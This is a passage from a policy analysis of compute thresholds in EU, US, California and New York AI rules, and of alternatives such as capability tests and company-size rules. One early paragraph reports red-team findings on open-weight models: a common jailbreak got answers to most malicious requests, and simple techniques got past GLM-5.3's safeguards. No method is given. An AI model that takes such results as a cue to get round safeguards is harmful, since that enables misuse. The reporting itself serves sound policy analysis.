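The gpt-oss study is again the nearest biological comparison for the European line. In summer 2025 the modified gpt-oss was about equal to o3, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 3 to 5 points behind it on SecureBio's tests. Both models were below 10^25 FLOP, and o3 was one level below ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just restricted. A year later CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT agent. GLM-5.2 may well match ChatGPT agent in biological knowledge, but that is an inference from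 its general ability.

The cyber dates are firmer, though each depends on a single kind of test. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability, also as a precaution. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks in June but reached only Opus 4.5's level on the cyber ranges. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but Irregular found it well behind the leading closed models on longer attacks. If Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos is right, Zhipu AI may have come close to it at writing exploits with about a hundredth of the compute.

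Open-weight models are also harder to safeguard than equally capable closed models, because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release. CAISI found in 2025 that a common jailbreak made DeepSeek-R1-0528 respond to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. A threshold that ignores safeguards can therefore exempt a model that is easier to misuse than one it covers.

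Still, in each case the hazardous ability appeared first in a leading closed model. A regulator who learned about it then would have had at least a few months' warning before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Anthropic tried to use that time by giving Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But four months is a short time for software makers to fix the flaws and for users to install the fixes, and the discoveries protect people only after both have happened.

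## How governments have kept, changed or dropped the numbers

No government has raised or lowered either number since 2023. The European Commission has kept 10^25 while reviewing it. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order that used 10^26 in January 2025, and his administration dropped an export rule that used the same figure that May. California and New York put 10^26 into law but paired it with a test of company revenue. Critics have variously proposed raising the thresholds, lowering them, replacing them with tests of what models can do, or regulating companies by size.

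### Europe reviews 10^25 and keeps it

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government urged the European Commission to update the AI Act's threshold by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin, as Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025). France also asked for new criteria and indicators for systemic risk, and for a pause in new legislation. The pause was compatible with updating the threshold, because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the Act.

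France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large is only 10% above 10^25 FLOP, so even a small increase would have taken the model out of the "systemic" category.

DeepSeek gave the Commission a reason to lower the threshold. In spring 2025 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons, the law firm that published *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown they could also reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He raised the problems of covering too many models and too few, and thought the Commission should adjust the number over time and supplement it with benchmarks. Pinsent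 Masons noted that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, while a lower one would reflect what DeepSeek had achieved.

In March 2025 the European Commission wrote that it could adjust the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, add further thresholds, or do both, and that its Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify models.

The next push came from the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to comply with the Act. They issued a statement on the day the Commission published the code in July 2025, and it appears on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when it covered a handful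 of models but might soon fail to single out the most advanced ones, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

The drafters stated their assumption as a number of providers but described the problem as a number of models, and the two counts give different impressions. Epoch AI's list from that summer has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but only twelve developers, which is within the drafters' range. Some of the twelve may not offer their models in the EU. Under the code, a provider can write one safety framework for all its models, although it has to assess each model's risks before release. By the drafters' own measure, the threshold still worked in mid-2025, but four more developers would have brought the count above their upper limit.

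They named several tools the Commission could use:

- update the threshold;
- set up a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption of systemic risk;
- explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability;
- announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

The last of these would keep the number but reduce what it requires. The drafters also wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to expand its safety unit to 100 people and add a team to follow technical developments. They had found that nobody was responsible for following them. That is a serious gap because the Commission has to change the threshold "when necessary", and someone has to notice when a change is needed.

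At the end of July, the Commission intended to brief member states on its plans for the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. Bertuzzi added that the Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold, along with a way to rebut the presumption.

No new number followed the September meeting. In October the European Commission (2025) published six outside studies on how to measure the compute, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models. Early in 2026 it listed its priorities for the year in an internal note. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on a press account of the note, reviewing the compute threshold was a priority, but working on the criteria for systemic risk was not. It was unclear whether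 the lower-priority items would have to wait until 2027.

That ordering is hard to reconcile with Regnier's statement. He had wanted benchmarks to supplement the threshold, and without better criteria the Commission would have to rely on it more heavily. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies.

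### Contesting the presumption

The Act already provides part of what Bengio and the drafters asked for. The European Commission says in its published answers that a provider can rebut the presumption with evidence that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end then. The provider can also send new information after notifying the Commission, which helps because it may have to notify before it can finish training the model and test it properly.

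The exemption procedure gives limited relief, since the duties apply once the model crosses the threshold and the provider has to comply while it waits for an answer. Safeguards generally aren't grounds for an exemption, because the test is whether the model would present systemic risk without them. A developer with an ordinary model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a good argument but no guarantee of a quick decision, which is presumably why the drafters asked for speed and reliability.

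### The European position in December 2026

The EU's threshold was still 10^25 when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect on 27 July, but it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses and left the AI Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. By 2 August, the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the Commission to models below the threshold, had held its first meeting, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

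The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their own models met the criteria for systemic risk, and it sent extra questions to the providers of those that did. The 2023 threshold finally had a practical effect, since it helped determine which providers had to answer more questions.

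*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office updated two of the Act's advisory bodies on new developments in AI in November: the Advisory Forum on the 16th and the AI Board, which represents the member states, on the 18th. The Forum's agenda included capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, but the newsletter mentions no change to the threshold at either meeting. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing it by early December.

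The debate had also moved towards enforcement. That month several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully. According to Uuk, they were concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute. Any threshold has this weakness, because a provider that understates its compute by a factor of two can escape a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 equally well.

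Outsiders also can't easily tell how many models the law now treats as posing systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. No list seems to be public yet. One would settle many of the uncertain cases in Epoch AI's count, at least for models offered in Europe.

The Commission has not explained the delay. One likely reason is that its two concerns require opposite changes, so addressing one would worsen the other. Another is that companies had spent a year preparing for the existing number. But Article 51 obliges the Commission to act when necessary, and Regnier had said the state of the art had changed in both directions by spring 2025. After that, it was hard to argue that no adjustment was necessary, even if the right one was unclear.

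### Washington drops 10^26

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules under Biden's order and kept 10^26 FLOP as the trigger for AI models. This was its first real opportunity to update the interim figure. Trump revoked the order four months later, before the department had finished the rules.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration also used the 10^26 figure for export control. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly limited sales of advanced chips abroad, but it also required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Unlike the order, this requirement was meant to stop rivals from getting the most powerful American models, and reports of safety test results would not have prevented that.

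Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt, so more closed models would have been released from control as open-weight models improved. The rule was therefore one of the few compute rules with a built-in way to adjust, although it could only become looser.

The export rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It cited burdensome requirements and damage to relations with the countries whose chip purchases the rule restricted. Neither this decision nor the revocation in January is good evidence about whether 10^26 was too high or too low. The department's objections had little to do with how much compute makes a model dangerous, and in January the new administration rejected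 the policies that contained the number without offering a better one.

The executive order of June 2026 uses classified cyber benchmarks instead of a compute threshold to identify models of concern. It came two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking ability. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 gave this approach some support in August, because it was much better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2, yet a count of pretraining operations would not have distinguished the two.

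Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't train on the questions, so a high score is less likely to come from memory. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are sound, and companies can't tell before training whether their models will score above the threshold. Hacking tests also can't detect whether a model helps with biological weapons, which were among the main dangers in the 2023 order.

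### California and New York add a revenue test

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on frontier models. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training (including compute), the model's measured abilities, and its effects once people use it.

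The experts thought compute was the most attractive measure of cost for now, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. They were sceptical of thresholds based only on generic features of a company, because a small company can build a powerful model and a large one may do little work on AI. They thought tests of risk and evidence of actual effects were promising, but saw practical difficulties with both. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to revise any threshold as the technology changed.

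Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such a model must publish certain information when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

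Unlike SB 1047's $100 million training-cost test, the revenue test doesn't depend on the price of compute, so a large company stays in the category however little it spends on training. A start-up that reaches 10^26 FLOP after prices fall has only the lighter duties until its revenue grows.

SB 53's heavier duties apply only when a developer meets both the compute and revenue conditions, so high revenue can't bring in a model below the compute threshold. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than 10^26 operations, the company's revenue made no difference to that model's legal position. In the bill's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might then require more legislation.

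California also requires its Department of Technology to review, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the definitions still suit the technology. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to enact. That is slower than the agency power in SB 1047, but the review has a deadline, unlike the European duty to act "when necessary".

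New York's RAISE Act started with a more elaborate test. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Covering distilled models would have avoided part of the gap that the Commission's exemption for distillation leaves in Europe. But a model distilled for $4 million would still have been exempt, even if it was just as dangerous.

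Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators also considered a frontier model bill, SB 315. Similar definitions across state laws spare companies from classifying their models separately for each one, but any weakness in the 10^26 threshold then affects every law that uses it.

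### Raising the number

The governments of France and Germany are the clearest supporters of a higher European threshold. Their best argument comes from the AI Act, which reserves the systemic-risk category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could meet that description in 2023 but usually can't now. If the AI Office has to examine many such models, it has less time for the most advanced ones.

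The drafters' statement shows how hard it is to choose the new value. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the duties were meant for. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have exempted o3 and could have exempted Opus 4, since the range of estimates for its training compute extends below that figure.

A smaller increase would have a similar problem. A threshold at a tenth of Grok 3's compute, or 4.6 × 10^25, would have kept a seemingly manageable six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has numerical estimates. Kumar and Manning tried out this kind of moving threshold in their forecast. The 19 exempt models would have included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's flagship when it came out. Raising the threshold removes models that are well behind the frontier in compute, but some of them are still at or near the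 frontier in ability.

Supporters can reply that the Commission could designate those few models individually. But it would then have to justify each designation, whereas now the provider has to argue for an exemption. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also let many more modifications escape the rules. When another company modifies a model with systemic risk and can't find out the original compute, the Commission uses a third of the threshold to decide whether that company becomes a provider with duties of its own. This cutoff would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25.

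### Lowering it or designating efficient models

Philipp Hacker wanted a threshold of 10^24 FLOP from the beginning, and the evidence for a lower threshold is better now than when he proposed it. GLM-5.2, which is probably below 10^25, matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. A threshold of 10^24 would also cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and every other model whose pretraining compute could be calculated in the earlier comparison of open-weight models.

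A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. The Swiss research model Apertus took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but is much less capable, so any compute threshold that includes DeepSeek-V3 also includes Apertus. Lowering the threshold to cover models it now misses would therefore burden the developers of more harmless ones, unless the extra duties become lighter or the AI Office can grant exemptions quickly.

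Individual designation avoids this trade-off because the Commission can pick out an efficient model and leave alone less capable models with the same compute. Regnier pointed to this power when he discussed DeepSeek, and Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider a widely used app like DeepSeek's. The Commission can also look beyond test scores, and it states in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

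Designation works best if the Commission finds the model early, but providers of models below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify it, so it depends on its own monitoring, outside reports and alerts from the Scientific Panel. For an open-weight model, a late designation can still oblige the provider to assess risks and report incidents, but the provider can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

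The Commission treats all versions from one pretraining run as a single model, so it would not have to designate each new version separately. Because GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, a designation of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would probably have covered GLM-5.3 when Zhipu AI announced it in August. A provider could ask for a reassessment, but under Article 52 it would have to wait at least six months and give new reasons.

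### Testing capabilities instead

Google proposed in 2023 that lawmakers classify models by their test results, and the American order of June 2026 does so for hacking. Regnier and the European code's drafters wanted capability tests only to supplement compute or provide additional thresholds. The argument for all of these approaches is that a good test would include GLM-5.3 and leave out Apertus regardless of their training compute, which in principle fixes both under-inclusion and over-inclusion.

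A model's distance from the frontier depends on who tests it and how, as the AISI and CAISI results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. A law would have to specify which test counts, how many attempts the model gets and how much reasoning it may use. Each choice could change whether a model passes.

Benchmark thresholds are harder to set for biology. Judging by Hong and colleagues' trial, a rule covering models that score above a set mark on biology benchmarks might include some that give little real help, at least to beginners working alone.

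Test results can also go out of date quickly. If a law had covered models that score at least 60 on DeepSWE, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash would have been exempt before its reinforcement learning and covered after it. The developer would have to repeat the test after every substantial round of training, which is a burden, although signatories of the European code already promise to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life.

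Governments also have to decide which models to test. If every developer had to run expensive evaluations to find out whether the law applied, universities and start-ups would bear much of the cost. Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, avoids that cost but leaves out models below the threshold. Cheap public benchmarks could be used to screen those models. Developers usually publish such scores already, and a regulator could order closer tests when a small model does unusually well.

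### Regulating by company size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further than California by proposing to make the developer the main target of regulation, identified for example by very high spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works as a whole. It may use powerful models internally before release, fail to protect its research, or combine several models in one product. A rule based on a single finished model can miss these risks.

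Their approach would solve a problem that SB 53 leaves open. Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same duties whether their latest flagship model took 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not change those duties. It would also exempt university projects such as Apertus. And lawyers can check a company's accounts more easily than outsiders can estimate the compute used in an undisclosed training run.

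The main objection is that a company below the cutoff can produce a dangerous model, and this problem will become more serious as algorithms improve. It already matters for open-weight models, because people everywhere can use one once a small company releases it. The California experts raised a related concern when they warned against relying on generic features of developers.

A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend billions on training and earn almost nothing. SB 53's revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties even if its model were far above 10^26 FLOP, while a test based on research spending would cover it. Spending is harder to define and audit than revenue, since a company with many businesses has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. But a laboratory may not try to sell products until long after it has trained a dangerous model.
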